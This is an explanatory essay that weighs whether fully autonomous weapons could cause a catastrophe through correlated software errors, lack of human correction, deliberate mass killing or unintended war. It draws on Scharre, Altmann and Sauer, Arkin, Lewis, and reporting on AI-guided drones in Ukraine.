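# Could fully autonomous weapons cause a catastrophe through speed, scale and error?

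## Autonomous weapons, degrees of human control and what counts as a catastrophe

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets with no further human decision after a person switches it on. Such weapons predate current artificial intelligence. Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles for more than forty years, because no sailor can aim by hand at something that arrives in seconds, and related systems now protect tanks and cities. Cheap computers and image recognition now allow weapons to search for other targets too, including trucks, fuel tanks and people.

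Some researchers and campaigners fear that fully autonomous weapons could do damage faster than anyone can stop it, that armed forces will field them in very large numbers, and that many could fail at once because they run the same software. Others think the danger is overstated, blame the way armed forces buy and use weapons, or expect machines to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides define words differently, especially "autonomous" and "catastrophe".

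When a machine "selects" a target, its software compares sensor data with a stored pattern, such as a radar signal or the outline of a tank, and commits the weapon to one match. If the match is wrong, the result is an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target.

### Three degrees of human control

The usual classification comes from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) sorts machines by what a person can do while the machine is working.

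A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has chosen or approved. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the missile's seeker onto a particular vehicle and fires. The missile then steers itself, but only toward that vehicle, and it has a single warhead.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a human watches and can halt it. One example is Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft that meet criteria its crew has set, and the crew can order it to stop. Scharre says only that the crew can intervene "in principle". A signal may take time to arrive, and a person needs time to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. The correction delay is the time between the start of a failure and the moment a human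 stops it.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets while no human can supervise it and intervene in time. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a small drone with a warhead. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. The crew does not know in advance which radar it will hit, if any. Scharre compares such a weapon to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns whether it worked properly only after coming home.

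These categories describe the degree of human control, not the sophistication of the software. Harpy dates from the last century and recognises little besides radar emissions, yet it is fully autonomous. A new drone that uses a neural network to follow a swerving car through smoke is semi-autonomous if it waits for a pilot to mark the car. A weapon can also change category during a mission. If an enemy jams the link to a supervised drone that is built to carry on without one, the drone becomes fully autonomous, even if its manual still classes it as supervised. A supervised gun is also fully autonomous if its crew needs ten seconds to react but has only four.

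The human's position matters because, in Scharre's account, controlling a machine means being able to predict how it will behave in a given place, including where it will fail, and to correct it when it does. Full autonomy removes the ability to correct, so safety depends entirely on prediction. Scharre measures the stakes by a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do if it failed, before a human corrects it or it runs out of ammunition. This depends on the correction delay, the task and the surroundings. A driverless car is more dangerous than a faulty toaster, and more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. By the same reasoning, a weapon that attacks radars over open sea could run uncorrected for hours and do less harm than one that attacks people in a town for a minute.

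Decision-support systems fall outside the classification. They gather and analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human, who decides, but they do not fire weapons. The Maven Smart System is the main one in American use. A bad recommendation can kill as many people as a bad shot if an officer approves it, but the harm happens only as fast as officers approve recommendations. If someone connected the system directly to a launcher and removed the officer, the combination would be an autonomous weapon.

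### What governments have defined

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the human operator's role rather than by technical sophistication. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind but sets conditions for design, testing and approval. It does not cover mines.

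The American directive's wording causes confusion because it counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. Phalanx and Harpy therefore both count as autonomous, although a crew can stop Phalanx but not Harpy. S.4697, a Senate bill before the U.S. Congress, is broader still. It covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. Read literally, the "or" would include a weapon that only identifies targets by itself.

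States have not agreed on a binding definition of autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition at all, but this has since partly changed. A Group of Governmental Experts has been discussing these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that includes a characterization of autonomous weapons, as its chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states in the consensus at 128.

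The agreed text is modest. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair calls the paragraph "a working characterization", and Turkey's delegate says for the record that it creates no new legal obligations. In November the treaty's members opened a path towards some international agreement, though the United States and Russia were reluctant to make it binding, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

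The substance is still useful because the delegates had to decide how much a human can settle in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September the chair made a finer distinction. If the people planning an attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation, the machine is working within a human choice. If they give it a class of objects and it determines which ones to attack, it falls within the group's characterization of an autonomous weapon. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Days earlier, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari had similarly called the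 capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

### Weapons that select their own targets in late 2026

Defensive systems that can automatically target incoming objects are well documented. Besides Phalanx, they include Israel's Trophy, which shoots down rockets aimed at a tank, and its Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets aimed at towns. The record is less settled for offensive weapons that search for targets on the ground. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", with Harpy a rare exception. Ten years later there are several claims from the war in Ukraine, but their quality is very uneven.

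Most "AI drones" in that war are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. A remote pilot finds and marks it, and software then keeps the drone on target for what soldiers call the last mile, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A searching drone is given only a place and a description, and its software chooses what to hit. The two types can look identical from the ground, but a homing drone may lose its target and strike something nearby, while a searching drone can fly perfectly and still choose the wrong target.

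The best-documented case of a searching drone is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone flying to a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was near, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

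Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that reporting by a Russian-language news site, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe this. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have been steering them. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, and the investigators say they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of object it would attack.

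Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model, so the hardware is not in doubt. The published account does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to a preprogrammed point needs no antenna either. The claim that software selected the target depends on a reading of the code by Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side of the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, described the same machine as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

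Even if every detail is right, the case is borderline. Humans chose the gas station. One could argue that its tanks were a specific group of targets that people had determined, or equally that "propane tanks" is a class from which the machine selected targets. Either way, nobody could have called the drone back.

A second claim would fit the definition much better, but there is much less evidence for it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a single test two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. On his account, people chose only an area for the attack, not a specific site. But Small Wars Journal qualifies the claim with "if true", and Kokhanovskyy sells drones,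 is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to drop its rule against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

Ukraine's army is moving in the same direction, though how far is unclear. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Russian-held Crimea that select targets independently; Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests by late August. Ukraine has also downed dozens of Russian drones with "AI-driven" systems, according to New York Times reporting that the blogger JL (2026) reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. That label covers anything from automatic aiming to automatic firing. In October, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă, for *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), that drones now find, follow and destroy targets but that people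 still decide whether to attack.

Homing drones are in mass use, and searching drones have probably reached combat in small trials. There is no public evidence that any army is using large numbers of fully autonomous weapons against people. Arguments about catastrophe are therefore mostly about weapons that armed forces could soon have, and they draw on experience with older, simpler ones.

### Three levels of harm

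"Catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes, and three of them should be distinguished. A mass-casualty accident causes thousands of unintended deaths. An unintended war is a war between major powers that neither side meant to start. A global catastrophe kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this last threshold for catastrophic risks from AI in general. The 100 million figure is higher than most estimates of deaths in the Second World War.

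These levels are far apart. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people. It would take a thousand errors of that size to make a mass-casualty accident, and more than 33 million to make a global catastrophe. Stray small drones will not cause a global catastrophe by themselves, so any argument that autonomous weapons could cause one has to include something more, such as deliberate mass killing or a war that goes nuclear.

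An argument can therefore succeed at one level and fail at the next. A faulty software update that sent several hundred drones against their own side's troops could be a terrible accident without starting a war, since no other state would have been attacked. For a war to start, the drones would have to hit a rival power, and its government would have to believe the attack was deliberate and respond with force. A higher level also doesn't always require more deaths. Mistakenly sinking one ship might start a war even if the sinking killed fewer people than a bad train crash. Similarly, a rebuttal showing that autonomous weapons are very unlikely to kill 100 million people doesn't establish whether they could kill five thousand.

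Assessing the risk starts with how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target and whether a human can stop them once they do. Error rate and correction delay together determine the size of a single failure, but not whether many failures happen at once. A thousand drones with the same fault may all go wrong on the same afternoon, whereas unrelated faults would cause a trickle of accidents that commanders can notice and learn from. Whether a failure escalates also depends a good deal on people, including whether a government that has just lost a ship or a barracks to a machine can tell that the attack was unintended, and whether it has time to ask.

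## The case that full autonomy could cause a catastrophe

The researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe do not all fear the same one. Some expect an accident, in which a fleet of weapons attacks the wrong people. Some expect a massacre that a government or armed group carries out deliberately, with far fewer helpers than it would once have needed. Others think machines could start a war between major powers, or make leaders readier to start one. These three routes to disaster draw on a common stock of nine premises:

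1. Targeting software will sometimes pick the wrong target in circumstances nobody foresaw, however well its makers test it.
2. When a fully autonomous weapon does this, nobody can stop it before it runs out of ammunition or ends its mission.
3. Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all.
4. Armed forces will use such weapons in large numbers, because a side that waits for human decisions will lose to a faster one.
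5. One person can launch any number of these weapons, since they need no operators.
6. Cheap versions that hunt people will reach governments and groups willing to commit mass murder.
7. In a crisis, rival states' weapons will react to each other too fast for leaders to follow, and in ways neither side could test beforehand.
8. Leaders will use force more readily if they risk machines instead of their own soldiers.
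9. A war between nuclear powers may become a nuclear war.

The accident route depends on premises 1 to 4. Deliberate mass killing depends on premises 5 and 6. It requires no malfunction, and it gets worse as the weapons work better. The route through war depends on premise 4 and either premise 7 or premise 8, and it leads to a global catastrophe only if premise 9 also holds.

### What one faulty weapon can do

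Scharre's 2016 analysis is the most careful version of the accident argument. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works under most conditions and that commanders could use it lawfully, at least in places without civilians, such as under the sea. He then asks what happens on the rare occasion when it goes wrong.

That depends on the weapon's damage potential, which he breaks down into five factors. One is inherent hazard, which depends on the weapon's munitions and targets. For example, 2,000-pound bombs are more hazardous than a taser. The others are the correction delay, how quickly the weapon attacks successive targets, its magazine depth (how much ammunition it carries) and its geographic reach.

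Scharre gives no formula, but the number of wrong attacks can be roughly estimated. If a weapon attacks *r* targets a minute and a human needs *t* minutes to stop it, it can make about *r* × *t* wrong attacks, up to the number of shots in its magazine. A gun that fires on four targets a minute can make about two wrong attacks if its crew takes thirty seconds to stop it. With no crew to stop it, it can continue until it runs out of ammunition, if enough things within range look like targets.

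Scharre has also compared a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. Soldiers beside a runaway gun can keep the barrel pointed somewhere safe and break the ammunition belt, but no one is beside a drone two hundred miles away. A drone that no longer obeys commands is a nuisance even if it has attacked nothing, and he likens it to a mad guard dog.

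### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre applies the framework to four weapons that home in on the signals of enemy radars. The American HARM missile and the Harpy are real. The other two are imaginary drones that carry several missiles and fly home afterwards. Only one of these drones asks a human for permission before each attack. All four weapons could use the same seeker, the sensor and software that recognise a target. A fault in this seeker could make it mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars.

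A High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) flies for only about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers a limited area, so it can be fooled only by something in that area during the flight. If the crew sees one missile go astray, they can stop firing.

A Harpy with the same fault can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for a target. It still destroys only one wrong target, because it blows itself up in the attack. The crew can stop launching Harpies but may have no way to recall those already in the air.

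A drone that needs human approval to fire also searches a wide area. When it identifies something as a radar, it sends the data to its controller, perhaps with a picture, and waits. A controller who wrongly approves the first target wastes one missile and learns that something is wrong. A fully autonomous drone would keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre supposes that such a drone might stay in the air for eight to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles.

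The two drones could have the same seeker, missiles and range, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the controller. This assumes that the controller examines the picture, and Scharre likewise says the controller needs enough information to make an informed decision. If the controller approves whatever appears on the screen, the two drones are equally dangerous.

The human decision at launch differs too. A HARM crew fires at a particular known or likely radar and can consider whether it stands in a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. Because a drone can return to base, commanders can also send it on patrol before fighting begins, which they cannot do with a Harpy. Even if its seeker worked perfectly, a fully autonomous drone on patrol in a tense week might destroy an enemy radar when nobody wanted a war.

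### Many copies of one mistake

Scharre then adds up the potential damage from all the weapons of one type operating at the same time. Fifty Harpies with a shared fault could destroy at most fifty wrong targets. Fifty fully autonomous drones with six missiles each could destroy three hundred. Fifty drones that need a controller's approval to fire could in theory do the same, but only if their controllers kept approving wrong targets after the first reports of trouble.

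Human forces have some protection against this kind of failure because people err in different ways. One soldier mistakes a farmer's pickup for an enemy vehicle, another hesitates, and a third is looking the wrong way. A single human mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers will make precisely the same one. Copies of a program will all make the same mistake if they meet the same conditions. A fleet of machines can therefore have a lower average error rate than human crews and still have a worse worst case. Suppose crews misidentify one target in a hundred, on scattered days, while machines misidentify only one in a thousand, but all on the same morning. The machines' errors could still lose a battle for their own side.

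The point about human diversity is sound, though soldiers are less independent than it suggests. A false intelligence report or a bad order can send a whole brigade against the wrong village. But some of those soldiers will see that the village is full of children and can report it by radio.

Every large program contains errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those best rates, the 20 million lines of software in the F-35 fighter would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but any that went unnoticed would be present in every aircraft. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a fault that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers. This is good evidence that copies of the same software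 can fail together, but weaker evidence that they would attack the wrong target together, because the F-22s' computers stopped working entirely.

Neural networks also make mistakes that no human would. Scharre describes an experiment in which networks that were generally as good as people at identifying objects mistook patterns resembling static for animals, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in real conditions. Enemies will also look for flaws to exploit. An enemy that learns how to make one drone attack its own side has every reason to wait until a decisive day and then use the trick on all the drones.

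It is less certain that armed forces will remove the human in the first place. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer say they think competition will push them to. They point out that a drone without a radio link has no delay between command and response, which gives it an advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. They quote Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, who said that his country would not let machines decide to kill but might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to. Scharre is more doubtful. He notes that jamming rarely cuts off all communication, so a controller in a nearby aircraft could often still approve targets over a short-range link. He considers the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". If he is right,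 armed forces have the least use for the autonomous weapons that most endanger civilians.

He also hedges the rest of the argument, comparing the risks of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons without predicting a disaster. A year earlier, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, he wrote that such weapons could work perfectly 99.99 percent of the time and fail badly in the remainder, but he did not claim to know the real figure. He follows the sociologist Charles Perrow in treating failures as normal accidents, which are rare but inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. He holds that nobody can reliably calculate their rate in advance. He also accepts that a human controller will not prevent every accident, and sees the controller's value in stopping the second and third.

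Scharre uses "catastrophic" to mean heavy civilian casualties, unintended escalation or mass fratricide along a front. The civilian casualties or the fratricide could amount to a mass-casualty accident if the weapons carried enough ammunition and were among enough people. A fleet that attacks radars would struggle to kill thousands of people, but one that attacks troops or vehicles near a city might. Even that fleet would run out of ammunition long before it had killed 100 million.

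### Mass killing on purpose

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Anthony Aguirre are among those who worry about autonomous weapons that work as intended. They argue that some of these are weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page on a campaign website, uses rifles as a comparison. An army that buys twice as many rifles cannot do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers to fire them. Small drones that find and kill people by themselves, which the page calls "slaughterbots", need no soldiers to fire them, so the harm they can do grows with the number of drones alone, and one person could activate hundreds or perhaps thousands.

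The page defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that a single person can use to kill many people directly. Diplomats usually reserve the term for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the campaigners' definition is broad. But it does identify something new, because a massacre with rifles needs many willing killers, some of whom may refuse, desert or talk, and drones could replace most of them. Unlike a nuclear bomb, drones could also select victims by face, apparent ethnicity or religious dress, which would make them useful to a government attempting ethnic cleansing.

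The argument also requires that such weapons spread, and its supporters have good reason to expect that they will. Autonomy is mostly software, as Altmann and Sauer observe, so people can copy or steal it, whereas a nuclear bomb takes ore, centrifuges and a large state programme. In 2017 they already thought it feasible to make a remotely controlled combat drone fire automatically whenever a simple program recognised a pattern. Even if such a drone often hit the wrong person, that would not deter a terrorist group from using it.

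It would not need special chips either. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues looked up the computing needs of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its computing specifications match those of a small Nvidia Jetson Orin module that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. Investigators later found computers from the same Jetson Orin family in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. But an attacker who wanted to kill thousands of people would still have to obtain thousands of drones and explosive charges, bring them within range of a crowd and launch them before anyone noticed.

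A few thousand drones that reached their targets could kill as many people as a mass-casualty accident. Even if such drones are called weapons of mass destruction, only a large state could build enough of them for a global catastrophe, and it would have to intend to kill on that scale.

### Wars that machines start or make easier

Autonomous weapons could do the most harm by starting a war, which might take only a few mistaken shots. Altmann and Sauer describe a scenario in which two rivals' swarms of armed drones are close to each other during a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire. Then a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions and swerves. The opposing swarm counter-attacks, the first swarm returns fire, and the crisis becomes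 a war before either government understands what has happened.

Neither side could rule this out by testing, because neither would let the other practise against its real software. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey illustrates the difficulty with two Amazon booksellers who used programs to set their prices automatically. In April 2011, each program kept raising its price in response to the other, until an out-of-print book called *The Making of a Fly* cost more than $23 million. Both programs were simple and predictable, but their interaction produced an absurd result. The analogy is imperfect, because a program can raise a price for ever whereas a swarm runs out of missiles and fuel. The exchange between the machines would therefore end, and how far the war went would depend on how the two governments responded.

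The "flash war" that Scharre describes is the same idea, named after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can pause a war. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said it might take several decades before large-scale fighting became too fast for humans. He added that commanders can give an officer a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", but he was not confident that a machine could follow it.

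Both men cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Sharkey writes that an autonomous system with the same inputs would have fired. That may be true, but the Soviet system only raised the alarm. The decision to launch lay with Petrov's superiors, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack.

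In his Scientific American article, Sharkey also imagines a war in 2040. A sensor glitch makes a Russian autonomous tank shoot down an airliner near the European border. The other tanks advance, and NATO's machines respond within ten seconds. After 22 minutes the tanks are approaching Helsinki, Riga and Kyiv, while leaders, their communications jammed, consider using nuclear weapons. The timing is unrealistic, since a modern tank covers about 25 kilometres in 22 minutes. More seriously, the story depends on two choices that a government could decline to make. Both sides have stationed armed machines at the border with permission to attack without orders, and have built them to keep fighting when they lose contact.

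Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely without malfunctioning. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms would tempt a government to strike first because they are cheap, put none of its soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against. Simmons-Edler and colleagues emphasise that war would become politically easier. A leader who sends machines to invade a weaker country will lose fewer soldiers and face less opposition at home. Small clashes between equally strong countries also become easier to start, and any of them may escalate. For the sake of argument, the researchers assume that the weapons meet basic ethical standards and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Better engineering would make the problem worse, since it would make war even easier for the attacker. Each war might kill fewer people, but more wars could raise the total number of deaths.

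Much of this also applies to remotely piloted drones, which already keep their pilots out of danger. Full autonomy lets an army use more drones, because it no longer needs a pilot for each one, and lets them fight where jamming would ground remotely piloted ones. So the argument that war becomes more likely when it is easier to wage is mainly about removing soldiers from the battlefield, and requiring a human to approve every target would not address it. A follow-up paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025), added unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar places to the list of dangers.

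A war between major powers would probably have to go nuclear to become a global catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places the greatest danger where AI systems are connected to nuclear arsenals. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms could be dangerous even without that connection. Armed with ordinary explosives, swarms could attack missile launchers, radar antennas and command posts, and they might help to find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Even if the attacker had little hope of destroying them all, the possibility of an attack would make the other side more nervous and distrustful in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer limit this claim to rivals that both have autonomous weapons. An enemy without them would have no machines for the swarms to trigger.

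These writers don't have to show that such a war is probable. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster*, imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with an 87 percent chance of success, unaware that it also has a 1 percent chance of escalating the conflict. The commander would probably consider the launch a good bet, and so would the next hundred commanders. If a war would kill 100 million people, raising its probability by a tenth of a percentage point adds 100,000 deaths on average, more than the number of lives autonomous weapons could save in many smaller wars. But Wallach's 1 percent and the tenth of a point are both hypothetical, and if autonomous weapons made such a war slightly less likely, the same calculation would favor them.

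## The case that the danger is overstated or lies elsewhere

Most sceptics accept that an autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target. Some think soldiers make that mistake more often. Others think armed forces would catch a dangerous fault before launch, or would refuse to use a weapon they could not control. Some add that even a weapon that went badly wrong would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the rest.

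### Machines may err less than soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes that he does not expect armed robots to behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that they can behave better than human soldiers do.

His first reason is that a robot has no life to lose. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching driver is a bomber may shoot to be safe. A robot could wait until it was sure, and its commander could accept losing it. Robots also feel no anger or desire for revenge. They could carry sensors better than human eyes, such as radar that works through walls, and combine reports from many sources before firing. Arkin thinks they could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. He says this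 probably contributed to the crew of the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot in a team of soldiers could report any crimes it observed, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

Arkin has good evidence that soldiers do not always behave ethically. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General's office published a survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10 percent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. But Arkin had no comparable figures for robots, because no robot could yet do a soldier's job.

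Arkin's laboratory has designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before a robot may carry it out. It blocks any attack that breaks a rule that programmers have derived from the laws of war or from the force's own orders about when to shoot. It also blocks any attack that a human commander's orders do not call for. However, a rule against shooting civilians is useless if the robot cannot recognise them, and Arkin lists recognising civilians among the unsolved problems. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (2017), he wrote that such technology was probably a decade or two from the battlefield. He opposes a total ban on autonomous weapons but told Communications of the ACM that he favours a moratorium until people understand them better.

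Some of the advantages he lists do not require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also in no danger and has no need to shoot first. Yet Larry Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, reports that drones in Afghanistan were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Those drones had human pilots, so the finding does not settle how autonomous ones would perform, but it suggests that removing the shooter from danger is not enough to protect civilians.

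Machines would also lack some human restraint. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15 percent of them had fired at enemy positions, though 80 percent had had the chance. Historians dispute that figure, but if soldiers are even somewhat reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines removes that reluctance along with their anger. A government planning a massacre could also write its own rules for Arkin's ethical governor, or leave it out.

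The main reply is Scharre's point that a better average can hide a worse worst case. But an average includes the worst case if someone can estimate how likely it is. Suppose that in a long war human crews would kill 1,000 civilians a year by mistake. Machines would kill 200 a year in ordinary errors, but each year there would also be a small chance of a shared failure that kills 20,000. If that chance is 1 percent, the machines kill an average of 400 people a year, fewer than the crews. At 4 percent they kill as many as the crews, and above that they kill more.

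Experience would not quickly show which of these figures was right. Even at 5 percent a year, there is a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without a shared failure. Expert judgement may not help much either. Scharre recalls that before the Challenger disaster, estimates within NASA of the risk of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. So Arkin may well be right about ordinary errors, and armed forces could adopt his robots because of an excellent record that contained no information about the rare failure.

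### Planning and approval before the shot

Lewis, who works at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US Navy, suspects that diplomats and campaigners in the debate about autonomous weapons are guarding against the wrong accident. He compares the debate to safety at the oil company BP, where a new chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

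He collected common fears from the press and international meetings, and checked each against the technology of the day and the way armed forces use weapons. He then went through the stages at which people control the use of force, from weapons testing and training to planning and the final decision to attack, and asked what AI could disrupt at each. He drew partly on studies of several hundred incidents in Afghanistan. He ran no experiment and estimated no probabilities, so when he calls a risk "low" he is giving an expert judgement.

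He gives that rating to four fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for what they do, and that they cannot tell fighters from civilians. He argues that the first assumes a general AI that can reason about anything, and he cites a researcher who thought this might be 50 to 250 years away. AI has since advanced much faster than such estimates implied, which weakens this part of his case. His objection also doesn't apply to Scharre's accident argument, because a radar-hunting drone without general intelligence can still mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one.

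Lewis's answer on telling fighters from civilians is stronger. A machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but not an insurgent from a farmer who keeps a gun for self-defence. Armed forces should therefore, he argues, approve each weapon only for settings where it can make the distinction. As for swarms of small drones that hunt civilians, he points out that the laws of war already forbid such attacks, and that other laws apply when a regime kills its own citizens in peacetime. That is a reason to doubt the need for a new treaty on the conduct of war, but someone might still carry out such a massacre even though it is illegal.

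Lewis's main argument is that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". Before anyone fires, a commander has set the aims, planners have chosen forces and weapons, and intelligence staff have studied the area. When civilian deaths in Afghanistan began to undermine the international force's mission, its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed these earlier stages. Staff spent longer learning what normal life in a place looked like, and planners positioned snipers beforehand so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. Soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the force killed fewer civilians. Lewis thinks armed forces could compensate for a machine's weaknesses in the same way.

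The risks that Lewis does take seriously are less dramatic. Training data may be biased. Software that keeps learning may change after testers approve it. Operators may trust a system too much, as in 2003, when the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery accepted its false report of a missile and killed a US Navy pilot. AI may also make it harder to know why a person became a target. Lewis compares this with American "signature strikes" in Pakistan, which killed unidentified people whose behaviour resembled that of militants.

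Lewis names two more risks that Scharre also fears: lost communications and the absence of a human who can override the machine. Lewis explains that military units constantly misunderstand one another and usually sort it out by talking. A weapon that is out of contact cannot do this, and he warns that this could lead to unintended escalation between states. He is therefore much closer to the pessimists on weapons that operate alone than his overall verdict suggests.

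His example from Afghanistan also has limits. The force there learned from hundreds of incidents over several years, whereas a fault shared by a whole fleet might cause its first hundred in an hour. Careful planning can keep a weapon away from a town, but it cannot correct the weapon after launch. Armed forces also differ greatly in how careful they are. Scharre cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began in 1963. In the 48 years before that, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, and it has never lost one that the programme certified. Yet in 2007 the crew of an American bomber flew six nuclear weapons across the country without knowing they were on board, and nobody noticed until the next day. If procedures can fail like that for nuclear weapons, they will probably fail somewhere for cheap drones.

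A companion report, CNA (2018), urges diplomats to focus on reducing unintended engagements rather than on how much control a human has. This advice makes sense when armed forces can count those engagements and learn from them, but it offers less guidance about a failure that has not yet happened.

### Commanders and weapons they cannot control

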